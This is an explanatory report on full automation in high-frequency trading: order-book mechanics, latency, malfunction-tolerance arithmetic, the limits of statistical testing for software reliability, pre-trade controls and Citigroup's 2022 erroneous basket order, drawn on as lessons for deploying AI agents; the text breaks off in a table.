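# Reliability and full automation in high-frequency trading, and what they suggest for AI agents

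## What an automated trading system does and what people still decide

In high-frequency trading, software sends, changes and cancels large numbers of orders within fractions of a second, usually for the trading firm's own account. Firms trade shares, futures and options this way on electronic exchanges. By the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), high-frequency firms had taken over most of the business of quoting prices to other traders. Their software is fully automated, meaning that no person approves individual orders, though people set its limits and can stop it. An AI agent is a system that uses a general AI model to plan and carry out a series of actions with tools. Anyone deploying one now faces the same choice of when to stop checking each action before it happens.

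### A small trade

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock or contract. The book lists the prices at which traders are willing to buy and sell, with the quantity at each price. Suppose the book for one stock shows buyers for 400 shares at $10.00 and sellers of 400 at $10.02. The highest buying price, $10.00, is the bid, the lowest selling price, $10.02, is the offer, and the two-cent difference is the spread. A trader in a hurry can take a price already in the book, while one who can wait posts a limit order, which names the worst price the trader will accept and can stay in the book until someone accepts it.

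A market maker posts limit orders to buy and to sell, and earns the spread between the two prices. Suppose its software bids $10.00 for 100 shares and offers 100 at $10.02. A pension fund sells it 100 shares at $10.00, and a moment later another investor buys 100 at $10.02. The market maker has earned $2 before fees and holds no shares. But if bad news cuts the share's value to $9.95 before the software cancels its $10.00 bid, a faster trader can sell it 100 shares at the old price, and the market maker loses $5. Traders call this sniping. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* likens the result to a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm has to spend on speed to avoid being the slow one, so all of them spend, and investors pay through the spread.

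Arbitrage is the other common strategy. If a second exchange shows a bid of $10.04 for the same share, a firm can buy 100 at $10.02 on the first, sell them at $10.04 on the second, and make $2 before fees. More often, the firm trades on price differences between products that are related but not identical. *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (2013) examines SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades in New Jersey data centres, and futures on the same index, which trade in Chicago. Between April 2010 and August 2012, the rate of trading in SPY rose about thirtyfold whenever the futures price changed, and these extra trades made up 15% of all SPY trades. *The Long and the Short End of the Latency Spectrum* (Schlamp, 2023), a talk for the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, describes a similar sequence in Europe. During US trading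 hours, American index futures move first, then European index futures, then individual shares. Some firms send American prices to Europe by short-wave radio, which is 9 thousandths of a second faster than the usual mix of microwave and fibre.

### One order from start to finish

The workflow runs from receiving market data to recording what the firm owns. It begins when the exchange broadcasts every change in the book in small packets of data. The firm's software decodes each packet and updates its own copy of the book. Suppose index futures have just ticked up, and the firm's model now forecasts that the share's price will be $10.04 in a few seconds. The offer is still $10.02, so the software's rule is to buy 600 shares at $10.02 or less.

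Those 600 shares are the parent order, the full quantity to trade. The first exchange has only 400 on offer at that price and a second has 200, so the software splits the parent into two child orders, one for each exchange. (High-frequency strategies often trade amounts small enough to send as a single order, so splitting matters more to a broker who spends a day buying half a million shares for a fund.) Before either child order leaves the firm, an automatic check called a pre-trade control compares the order's price, its size and the position it would create against the firm's limits, and can block the order.

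The order then crosses the network to the exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. Another firm has already bought 100 of the 400 shares, so this child order buys 300. The unfilled 100 either wait in the book as a bid at $10.02 or lapse, depending on the instruction attached to the order. The exchange sends back an execution report, and the firm's software adds 300 shares to its position record. The second exchange reports 200 more, bringing the record to 500, which the software uses for its next decision.

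The software relies on its position record while that record is still provisional. In *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025), a technical guide for traders on its markets, the exchange operator Deutsche Börse explains that news of a futures trade appears on its public data feed a median of 7.5 microseconds (millionths of a second) before the private report reaches the firm that traded. The guide recommends using the public feed to update positions quickly. It also tells firms to confirm those positions afterwards against slower trade notifications, because the exchange's matching engine holds orders in memory and everything it first sends out is preliminary.

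### Why nobody approves each order

Exchanges and engineers publish fairly exact times for these stages. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) studied more than a year of market data for one heavily traded futures contract at CME, the Chicago exchange, and also timed a live receiving system. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) measured the reaction times of 1,469 adults whose only task was to press a mouse button when a bull's-eye appeared on a screen.

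| Stage | Typical time in microseconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Market data reaches a firm's server in the exchange's own data centre | about 2 | Deutsche Börse |
| Software reads a message and updates its copy of the book | about 1 | Maciejewski |
| The firm's whole chain, from incoming packet to outgoing order | a few to a few tens | Maciejewski |
| Fastest reactions, from market data leaving the exchange to an order coming back | under 2.83 | Deutsche Börse |
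| Order passes from the exchange's network card to its matching engine | about 12 | Deutsche Börse |
| A person sees a signal and presses a button | about 213,000 | Woods and colleagues |

The execution report takes longer. *T7 Latency Roadmap* (Lohr, 2019) gives a median of 53 microseconds between a futures order's arrival at Deutsche Börse's gateway and the exchange's response. The exchange has upgraded the system since then.

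The firms with the fastest reactions in the table must have worked out in advance what to send and on what signal, because they have no time to make a fresh forecast. Deutsche Börse's own cables and switches account for at least 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of the round trip, and about ten participants react in under 2,830 in the most active products, which leaves at most 43 nanoseconds for their own equipment. Some start transmitting an order when the first bit of a packet arrives, before they have received the price and quantity in it. If the rest of the packet is of no interest, they redirect the outgoing message, while still sending it, to an address where the exchange's switch discards it. Eurex, Deutsche Börse's derivatives market, set up that address in July 2020 because so many speculative messages were reaching its system.

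The 213 thousandths of a second that people needed to press a button is about 75,000 times as long as this. Detecting the bull's-eye alone took 131 thousandths. A person approving an order would also have to read it and decide whether to approve it. Deutsche Börse lets a single connection send up to 250 messages a second, so more than fifty could go out in the time a person takes to press a button, and a firm can hold hundreds of connections. In the example, the shares at $10.02 would have been gone long before anyone had read the order. Even small delays cost money. *C++ Design Patterns for Low-latency Applications Including High-frequency Trading* (2023) cites a regression on one German-traded stock in which a 1% increase in delay was associated with a 0.9% higher likelihood that the book would move against the trader.

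The argument from speed applies only to strategies that compete on speed. A fund buying half a million shares over a day could well have a person sign off the parent order. The argument explains why firms that wanted this high-speed business had to give up approving each order. It does not show that the software was dependable enough to run without approval, and somebody still had to find a substitute for the missing check. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, took up that problem in its 2013 *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, writing that regulators and firms had to re-evaluate safeguards built around human judgment and human speed.

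### Who decides what

In a fully automated system, software sets the price, size and timing of each order, picks the exchange and cancels the order if conditions change. People decide which strategies run and in which markets, how large a position or loss to allow, when to change the code and when to switch the system off. They make these decisions over minutes or months, and each one affects many orders.

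In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Many kept a detailed inventory that recorded each algorithm's intended behaviour, its owner, the people approved to operate it and the markets it traded in. Algorithms often needed approval from a wide range of departments before they went live, and some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, however minor. But some inventories left out who could operate an algorithm, and in certain cases nobody had written down who was responsible for the pre-trade controls, so decisions formally left to people may have had no particular person responsible for them.

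Trading can be automated to different degrees. At the lowest, the software only displays the forecast of $10.04, and a trader types in the order. At the next, it prepares the order for 600 shares and waits for a person to approve it. At the third, it sends orders by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under full automation, it acts alone within limits, and no one has to watch any given order. A firm may use several of these arrangements at once. FIA, the Futures Industry Association, told the CFTC that its trading-firm members use manual, automated and hybrid methods.

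EU law counts trading as algorithmic when a computer program determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. It excludes software that only routes orders or handles confirmations. This definition is hard to apply in practice. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, issued a nonbinding briefing on algorithmic trading in February 2026 because national supervisors had been overseeing it in different ways.

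At high-frequency speeds, even if a supervisor notices a fault and presses a button within one second, the system may already have sent 250 messages on each connection. The supervisor can end a fault that persists but cannot catch the first bad order, so automatic limits have to protect against that one. Exchanges also impose some limits of their own. Deutsche Börse rejects messages above a connection's permitted rate and, on its fastest connections, cuts the firm off after more than 750 rejections in a row. It says it does this to protect its system from clients' malfunctioning software.

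### Malfunctions and losing trades

A malfunction is behaviour that the firm did not intend. Suppose the forecast in the example was wrong, and the share falls to $9.99, where the firm sells its 500 shares at a loss of $15. This is not a malfunction, because a sound strategy loses on many of its trades and the firm allowed for that when it approved the strategy.

Suppose the second exchange's report of 200 shares goes missing. The position record shows 300 shares when the firm owns 500, so the software orders another 200 and the firm ends up with 700. If the price then rises to $10.04, the firm makes $4 on the extra 200 shares, even though the system malfunctioned. If the fault recurs on every order, the software will keep buying shares it has no record of until something stops it. Profit and loss is therefore a poor measure of reliability, especially over a short period, because a system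 can make money while malfunctioning or lose it while working correctly. Firms are responsible for their own bad investment decisions, but ESMA, the regulator, is concerned about malfunctions. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) describes pre-trade controls as a way to prevent erroneous orders and system malfunctions that could disrupt the market.

The distinction depends on someone having decided beforehand what the software should do. Recording that decision is one practical use for the statements of intended behaviour in the inventories that the FCA saw. The distinction is also harder to draw when several firms' systems interact. *AI and the stock market* (Goehmann, 2025) attributes the US share crash of 6 May 2010 partly to many algorithms with similar settings triggering one another. Each of them may have done what its owner designed it to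 do.

### How much trading is automated

How much trading is automated depends heavily on what one counts. The best recent figures come from the National Stock Exchange of India, which classifies its own turnover. Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues (2026), in the exchange's monthly review, *Market Pulse*, put algorithmic trading at 57% of turnover by value in its share market in April to June 2026, up from 39% in the year to March 2015. In equity derivatives, the share rose from 50% to 66% over the same period, though it had been 70% in the year to March 2025. These figures cover only one country's market, but the exchange handles about half of the world's equity futures and options by number of contracts.

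"Algorithmic" also covers much more than high-frequency trading, including the software that brokers use to execute a fund's large orders. A closer proxy is the share of turnover that comes from servers inside the exchange's data centre, where speed-sensitive firms put their machines. That was 43% in shares, a record, and 59% in equity derivatives, though not everyone who rents space there trades at high frequency.

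The figures for high-frequency trading itself are older and less certain. An undated WatersTechnology article, *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, puts it at just over half of US share volume and between 24% and 43% of Europe's. Much of the European range may come from differences in how high-frequency trading is identified. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, a study of 100 stocks in nine EU countries in May 2013, found that the available methods give widely differing results and that none captures it exactly.

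Other figures use different measures or leave the measure unspecified. Goehmann estimates that algorithms conduct 60 to 70% of trades, but does not specify a market or a counting method. Cocksedge, in *Beyond the Data*, reports that about 63% of hedge funds answering a 2025 survey use algorithms for more than half of their trading, which is a share of firms rather than of trades. CFTC (2019) staff counted orders and found that the automated share rose across 30 US futures contracts between 2013 and 2018. The automated share of orders tends to be higher than the automated share of trades, because high-frequency software cancels most of the orders it sends.

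## Working out how much error a trading system can be allowed

A high-frequency firm can fail to profit on half its trades and still make money nearly every day, but one malfunction can cost it more than a year's earnings. To decide how reliable its software has to be, the firm needs to know how often it malfunctions and how much each malfunction costs before someone or something stops it.

### Many losing trades, few losing days

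The American market maker Virtu Financial averaged about 5.3 million trades a day in 2014 and closed 49% of its positions at a profit, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2015), filed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Yet it had only one losing day in 1,485 trading days, or just under six years. Elsewhere the same filing counts one losing day since 1 January 2008, about seven years, so the two periods do not match.

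After exchange fees and other direct costs, Virtu's trading brought in an average of $1.726 million a day in 2014, or about 33 cents a trade. Such a small average can still produce steady days. Suppose 49% of trades win $1.71 each and 51% lose $1. A single trade is then close to a coin toss, but over 5.3 million unrelated trades luck nearly evens out, and the day's total will usually fall within about $3,000 of $1.7 million. Real trades are not all unrelated, since many lose together when a price jumps. Virtu limits this by trading more than 11,000 products and by hedging, or offsetting a holding in one product with an opposite holding in a related one.

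The one losing day seems to have had a different cause. *Virtu Never Loses (Well, Almost Never)*, a forum post quoting a Bloomberg article, attributes it to a special dividend, a one-off payment to shareholders, that the firm missed. The mistake threw off Virtu's model and caused a seven-figure loss. This looks much more like a malfunction than bad luck, and even a loss at the top of the seven-figure range would have equalled only about six days' income. Other malfunctions might cost more. Virtu warned investors that flawed strategies, late or inaccurate market data, or human error in setting risk parameters could cause material losses. The record of losing days also stops in 2014. The overview in Virtu Financial's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2015), filed that November, repeats the 49% figure but does not give a count of losing days.

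### How errors add up along the workflow

A trading system's workflow can be divided into five stages: reading market data, deciding, building the order, checking it against limits, and recording what was bought or sold. If each stage works correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance that all five do is 0.999^5, or 0.99501, so about 4,990 orders in every million will be flawed. If each stage works correctly 99.9999% of the time, about 5 in every million will be. At 5.3 million orders a day, the first rate produces roughly 26,000 flawed orders a day and the second roughly 26.

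Most of these flaws would do little harm. An order's price might be a cent off, or the exchange might reject the order. A costly malfunction usually requires a flaw that repeats, so the calculation's main assumption matters. Multiplying the stages together assumes that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one stage doesn't make a mistake at another more likely.

Shared faults break that assumption, though they do not raise the total much. The total would be 5,000 flawed orders per million if the five stages never erred on the same order, and 1,000 if they always erred together. Errors that bunch in time are a greater danger. The missing execution report described earlier, for example, could distort every later order. Five thousand flawed orders in an unbroken run, all buying the same share, could bankrupt a firm, while the same number spread over a day might go almost unnoticed.

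Shared faults also weaken the checks. If the four stages other than the pre-trade control each handle 99.9% of orders correctly, they produce about 4,000 flawed orders per million. A control that misses one flawed order in a thousand lets about four of those through. But if the control reads the same faulty position record as the trading software, it may pass every order that the fault produces.

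*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli from NASA's Langley Research Center, shows how much a system's reliability can depend on whether its parts fail independently. In one example, three separately written versions of a program vote on each answer, and each version is wrong once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the chance of a failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If they don't fail independently, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

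Experiments have contradicted the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe one in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Duplication can still be worthwhile. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, cite a later analysis of the same experiment in which a vote among three versions was five to nine times as reliable as a single version, though a firm that had multiplied the versions' failure rates together would have expected a far larger gain.

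### The break-even rule

Under the simplest decision rule, a firm should automate if the average daily gain is greater than the probability of a malfunction on a given day multiplied by the average loss from one. The gain is the extra profit from full automation over the next best arrangement, such as having a person approve each order. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the break-even daily malfunction rate.

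Take an invented firm that gains $50,000 a day from automation and loses $2 million for every minute that a malfunction continues.

| How the malfunction ends | Loss | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| A person stops it after 10 minutes | $20 million | 1 in 400 days |
| A person stops it after 1 minute | $2 million | 1 in 40 days |
| An automatic limit stops it after 3 seconds | $100,000 | 1 in 2 days |

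The trading software is the same in all three rows. Stopping it 200 times as fast lets the firm tolerate 200 times as many malfunctions, so a day of engineering on the stopping mechanism may be worth more than a day on the strategy. At the break-even rate the firm gains nothing on average from automating, so in practice it would want malfunctions to be much rarer than that. For instance, if the software malfunctions once in 800 days and a person takes 10 minutes to stop it, the firm would keep an average of $25,000 of its $50,000 a day.

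The bottom row applies only if the limit always works. If the limit fails in one malfunction out of 100, and a person then stops the system after 10 minutes, the average loss is 99% of $100,000 plus 1% of $20 million, or $299,000. The break-even rate becomes one malfunction in about six days. Two-thirds of that average loss comes from the malfunctions in which the limit fails. If the limit fails one time in ten, the break-even rate is one malfunction in 42 days.

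Limits can also reduce profit by stopping a system that is working properly. Virtu Financial says its risk system freezes any strategy whose revenues or losses go beyond preset limits, then alerts managers. The limits apply to revenues as well because a strategy that suddenly earns too much may be malfunctioning. Virtu accepts that these freezes may cost it some profit in extremely volatile markets.

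### Why the average can mislead

The break-even rule works for a firm that can pay for its malfunctions and carry on. Suppose instead that the invented firm has $10 million of capital, relies on a person who takes 10 minutes, and has one malfunction in 800 days. The rule favors automating because the firm gains an average of $25,000 a day after malfunction losses. But one malfunction costs $20 million, and the firm would have to save all its gains before such losses for 200 trading days to be able to cover that. The chance of a malfunction in that time is about 22%, and if one happened, the firm would go bankrupt and be unable to earn the money back in later years.

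The firm therefore needs a second rule capping the loss from any one malfunction at an amount it can survive, so a tolerance has two parts, a maximum rate and a maximum loss. With the three-second limit, it would take 100 malfunctions to use up the $10 million. Large firms need a cap as well. Virtu held $75.9 million in cash at the end of 2014, which would last 38 minutes at the invented rate of $2 million a minute. Knight Capital, a bigger name than Virtu in American share trading at the time, came close to failing after a faulty software release in 2012.

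A firm's own calculation also leaves out any loss it cannot pay. The owners of the $10 million firm can lose only $10 million, so their break-even rate is one malfunction in 200 days. Its brokers and trading partners bear the other $10 million. The break-even rate for the whole loss is one in 400 days, so the owners are willing to accept twice as many malfunctions as they would if they had to pay all of it.

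Some of the harm may never appear as an unpaid debt, because faulty orders can move prices and people who trade at those prices lose money. If a malfunction costs outsiders a further $20 million this way, the break-even rate tightens to one in 800 days. Defaults can also spread through a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. Virtu warned its investors that a clearing house's failure to manage a default could lead to a systemic market failure. A regulator that counts these losses has good reason to set a stricter tolerance than the firm would choose, but how strict depends heavily on the size of the outside losses, which is hard to estimate.

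### What a clean test can prove

Once the firm has a target, it has to find out whether its system meets it. The most direct evidence is a long run with no malfunctions. If each day independently has a chance *p* of a malfunction, the chance of *n* clean days in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the daily rate is below a target of 1 in 400, the firm needs a run long enough that a system with a rate of 1 in 400 or worse would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without a malfunction. That takes 1,197 days, or nearly five years of trading.

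As a shortcut, the time a system must run without a failure can be calculated as 3 divided by the target failure rate for 95% confidence, or 4.6 divided by that rate for 99%, which here gives about 1,840 days. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, that uses the same multipliers. In that table, claiming a rate of one dangerous failure in a billion hours at 95% confidence requires 3 billion hours without a failure.

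If the system malfunctions once during the test, the test has to run for about 1,900 days to support the same claim. Virtu had one losing day in 1,485. If that was its only malfunction, its record would support a claim, at 95% confidence, of no more than one malfunction in about 313 days, which falls short of 1 in 400. Counting only losing days probably overstates the firm's reliability, because an average profit of $1.7 million a day can hide many small malfunctions.

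Few firms could run the test anyway. Daniels and Tudor note that a clean record applies only to the version of the software that produced it, on the same hardware and under the same conditions of use. After any change, the firm must restart the count unless it can show why the change does not matter. A firm that updates its code every month will never reach 1,197 days. Running ten copies for 120 days each would not help, because all ten would run under the same 120 days of market conditions.

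The three-second limit makes the test far shorter. A firm that can tolerate a malfunction every two days needs only five days without one to show, at 95% confidence, that its system malfunctions less often than that.

### The 1993 papers on very high reliability

Aircraft makers face a much harder version of this problem. Critical systems in civil aircraft must usually have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is less extravagant than it sounds, because it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure across 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. They then ask whether anyone could know before an aircraft enters service that its software is this reliable.

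Their central result applies to a system that has run without failure for a time *t₀*, judged by an observer who began with no opinion about its reliability. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failure is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours has to watch a billion clean hours first. By this formula, a trading system with 1,200 clean days behind it has an 83% chance of getting through the next 250 without a malfunction.

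Other evidence could justify a more favourable starting opinion, but it would have to be very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

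Littlewood and Strigini go through the other sources of confidence and find each of them limited:

- Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, testers ran the software for about 12 times as long and made the average time between failures less than 4 times as long. A fix can also add a new fault worse than the old one.
- A good history of past projects proves little when there are few of them. After 10 successes in 10 attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should still put the chance that the next one fails at 1 in 12.
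- A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Combining these kinds of evidence helps, they argue, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion by calculating how long testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single test copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also consider extrapolating from the rate at which bugs disappear. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend held, testers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach aircraft standards, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

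*Design for validation* starts from the case of the Airbus A320, which the British aviation authority certified even though its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. By 2014, A320-series aircraft had made more than 62 million flights.

Trading firms need much less reliability. One malfunction in 400 days of 6.5 trading hours each is one in 2,600 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. Their impossibility argument concerns failure rates below one in 10 million hours, so it does not show that a trading firm's target is unprovable. The target is still hard to prove because a firm's software and market rarely stay unchanged for long enough.

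### Objections and later work

Daniels and Tudor reject the statistical approach. They argue that software failures should not be treated as random, because software does not wear out and will fail every time the same circumstances recur. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would run for about 35,000 hours without a fault and then fail on 29 February 2020. Virtu's missed dividend seems to have been a similar case, in which the software ran well until an unusual event occurred.

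Defenders of the statistics reply that the inputs are random, because nobody knows when the one that causes a failure will come. This is a fair answer for inputs that arrive unpredictably, but a poor one for leap days and for any fault that depends on what the program has already done. Both sides would still distrust a failure-free record from conditions unlike those the system will face, and the 1,197-day figure is best read as a minimum.

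Later statisticians have tried to build that distrust into the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies its method to a nuclear plant's protection system and concludes that assuming independent tests can make an assessment extremely optimistic. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), one reason is that the software may have passed only because all the test inputs were easy. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst conclusion consistent with what an assessor can justify believing. It also notes earlier findings that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

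In trading, the easy inputs are quiet days. If a system malfunctions only on days of market stress, and one day in 100 is stressful, a test of 1,200 days will contain about 12 stressful days. Even if the system runs without a malfunction on all 12, its malfunction rate on stressful days could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Averaged over all days, that rate meets the target of 1 in 400. But stressful days tend to come together, and in a crisis lasting ten days, a system with a 22% rate would have about a 92% chance of malfunctioning at least once.

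In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument after two decades and stood by its main conclusion. They wrote that cheap computing had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that checks the results could be trusted. A trading firm that replays ten years of market data in a week has the same problem, because recorded prices cannot react to its orders. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and a few lines of code in a nuclear protection system may allow much stronger claims than an air traffic control network.

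Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a partial solution. Careful development may justify some confidence that a program has no serious faults, and a program without them will not fail seriously however long it runs. If that confidence is 90%, the chance of running for any number of days without a serious failure is at least 90%. To guard against the 10% chance that the program does have a serious fault, they propose starting with a small fleet and a short period, then using each period without failure to justify a larger fleet and a longer period. They present this as an explanation of how aircraft certification already works, and propose experiments to test the numbers.

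A trading firm could copy the method by starting with small positions and raising them as it accumulates days without errors. But it would have less evidence to rely on than an aircraft maker, because each new release of the code could contain new faults.

The newest work no longer requires a test with no failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a developer can fix or plan for failures it has seen, and considers how likely the next session is to produce a new kind. The classic estimate, from 1953, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If 5 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session produces a new kind is about 0.5%.

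Li and colleagues add an upper bound on the probability of a new failure. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as it falls below a chosen threshold. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it was tighter than the simpler alternatives they tried. It applies to a stable system whose test tasks resemble its future work or differ from it in a known way. It doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do, so the developer still has to work that out.

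### Testing the limit instead of the strategy

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini had already suggested another way to avoid the problem, which was to design systems that don't need extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants relied on separate and redundant safety mechanisms for the rest of the reliability they needed.

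A trading limit can serve the same purpose, and it is much easier to test than a strategy. To show that a strategy malfunctions less than once in 400 days, the firm has to wait for the days to pass. A limit only has to act when something goes wrong, so engineers can test it as often as they like by feeding it bad orders. Showing at 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 malfunctions takes 299 trials without a failure, or about five hours at one a minute. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, which a machine could finish in under nine hours at one a second.

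Butler and Finelli found the same contrast between fast and slow systems. If each test takes a tenth of a second, proving aircraft-level reliability takes more than a million years for a system that handles ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that handles a single input a month. They warned that each test of a slow system usually takes longer than a tenth of a second.

The trials test only the faults that the engineers think of, and a real malfunction may take a form that nobody tried. Engineers also learn little from them about a limit that shares a fault with the strategy it is meant to stop. A limit that keeps its own record of the firm's position, built directly from the exchange's reports, can still catch the extra orders when the strategy's record is wrong.

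## Setting limits that block bad orders before they reach the market

Checking an order against pre-trade limits takes only simple arithmetic. The hard parts are choosing the limits and making sure that no order can reach an exchange without passing the checks.

### One order through six checks

The example here is an order to buy 400 shares at $10.02 in a stock that last traded at $10.01. The limits below are invented, and firms do not all apply such limits in the same sequence.

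The order first goes through the price collar, which rejects orders priced too far from a reference price, here the last trade. A 5% collar allows prices from about $9.51 to $10.51, so the order passes. If a slipped decimal point had made the price $100.20, the collar would have blocked the order. But it would allow a bid of $10.50, which could overpay by 48 cents a share, and it cannot detect that a buy order should have been a sell order. Firms can base the collar's width on how far the price normally moves while an order is live. If the collar is too narrow, it blocks the firm's orders when prices move fastest, which may be when the firm most needs to hedge.

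The next checks are the maximum size and maximum value of an order, say 5,000 shares and $50,000. The order is for 400 shares worth $4,008, so it passes both. A firm needs both limits because an order for 5,000 shares of a $700 stock would pass the size limit despite being worth $3.5 million, and an order for a million shares at a mistaken price of one cent would pass the value limit because it would be worth only $10,000. A sensible starting point for both limits is the largest order the strategy has good reason to send. The share's average daily volume matters too, since the same order moves the price of a thinly traded share much further. Neither limit catches a large total sent as many small orders.

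The duplicate check looks for the simplest form of that pattern, identical orders sent in quick succession. If it allows three identical orders per second, this order passes because it is only the second. The check catches a program that never hears back from the exchange and keeps resending the same order, but not one that changes the quantity by one share each time. Market makers often have good reason to repeat an order, so the firm has to look at how often the strategy repeats orders on busy days before setting the limit.

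A message-rate limit counts orders without checking what they contain. If the limit is 100 messages a second, the 40th order in a second passes. The limit stops a program caught in a fast loop, but not a slow fault. A program that sent one unwanted 400-share order every second would buy about $240,000 of stock a minute without coming near the limit. The limit would also allow 100 orders a second at the maximum value of $50,000 each, or $5 million a second. The firm has to set the limit above the strategy's busiest legitimate second and decide whether cancellations count towards it. If they do, a market maker might be unable to withdraw outdated quotes during a price jump.

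The position limit catches the slow fault. Suppose the strategy may own at most 5,000 shares, already owns 4,300, and has bids for another 500 waiting in the book. It then sends an order for 400 more. The order would pass if the control counted only shares already owned, because the total would be 4,700. But if every order filled, the strategy would own 5,200 shares, so the control rejects the new order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, governs algorithmic trading in the EU and, in a retained version, the UK. It requires firms to include every order in these calculations as soon as they send it. If the strategy started with no shares or waiting orders, the slow fault would get only twelve orders through. The firm sets the limit according to the loss it can bear. If it will accept losing $5,000 in a sudden 10% fall, it can hold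 about 5,000 shares at $10. A position limit fails if the firm's record of its position is wrong.

Suppose the strategy tries again with 200 shares, which the position limit allows. The last check is the firm-wide capital threshold. If the firm allows itself $10 million of exposure and has used $9.6 million, the extra $2,004 fits, and the order goes to the exchange. This check catches many strategies doing the same thing at once. Without it, if 300 strategies each bought their full $50,000 of stock, the firm would hold $15 million although none had broken its own limit. The check does not stop the firm from losing money on what it already holds. Keeping one running total across many servers takes time, so a firm may divide the threshold among them in advance, which leaves some capacity unused. Under RTS 6, the firm's market and credit limits must reflect its capital, clearing arrangements,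 strategy and risk tolerance, as well as how long it has traded by algorithm and how much it relies on outside vendors.

Exchanges repeat some of the checks. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires UK trading venues to run their own price collars and limits on order size and value. But an exchange does not see what a firm holds elsewhere, so its checks cannot replace the firm's position limit or capital threshold.

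### Blocks and warnings

A hard block stops an order and the trader cannot override it, while a soft block shows a warning that the trader can dismiss. Soft blocks suit orders that are unusual but often right, such as a fund's very large sale. In a fully automated system, nobody reads the warning before the order goes out, so a soft block can only raise an alarm, and any limit that has to stop an order must be a hard block.

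Sometimes a hard block stops an order that the firm still wants to send. RTS 6 allows the firm to override the block, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the override, and a designated person has to authorise it.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order screen had one field for the value of a basket of shares and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created sell orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

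The trader checked the size in a third field, which multiplied the quantity by an index price. Because the price feed was unavailable, the system had used a price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms. One soft block was for baskets above $100 million, but its message, at the bottom of the list, said only that the system could not calculate the basket's value without market data. The trader overrode the soft warnings. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

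| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on single orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the algorithmic trading system because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
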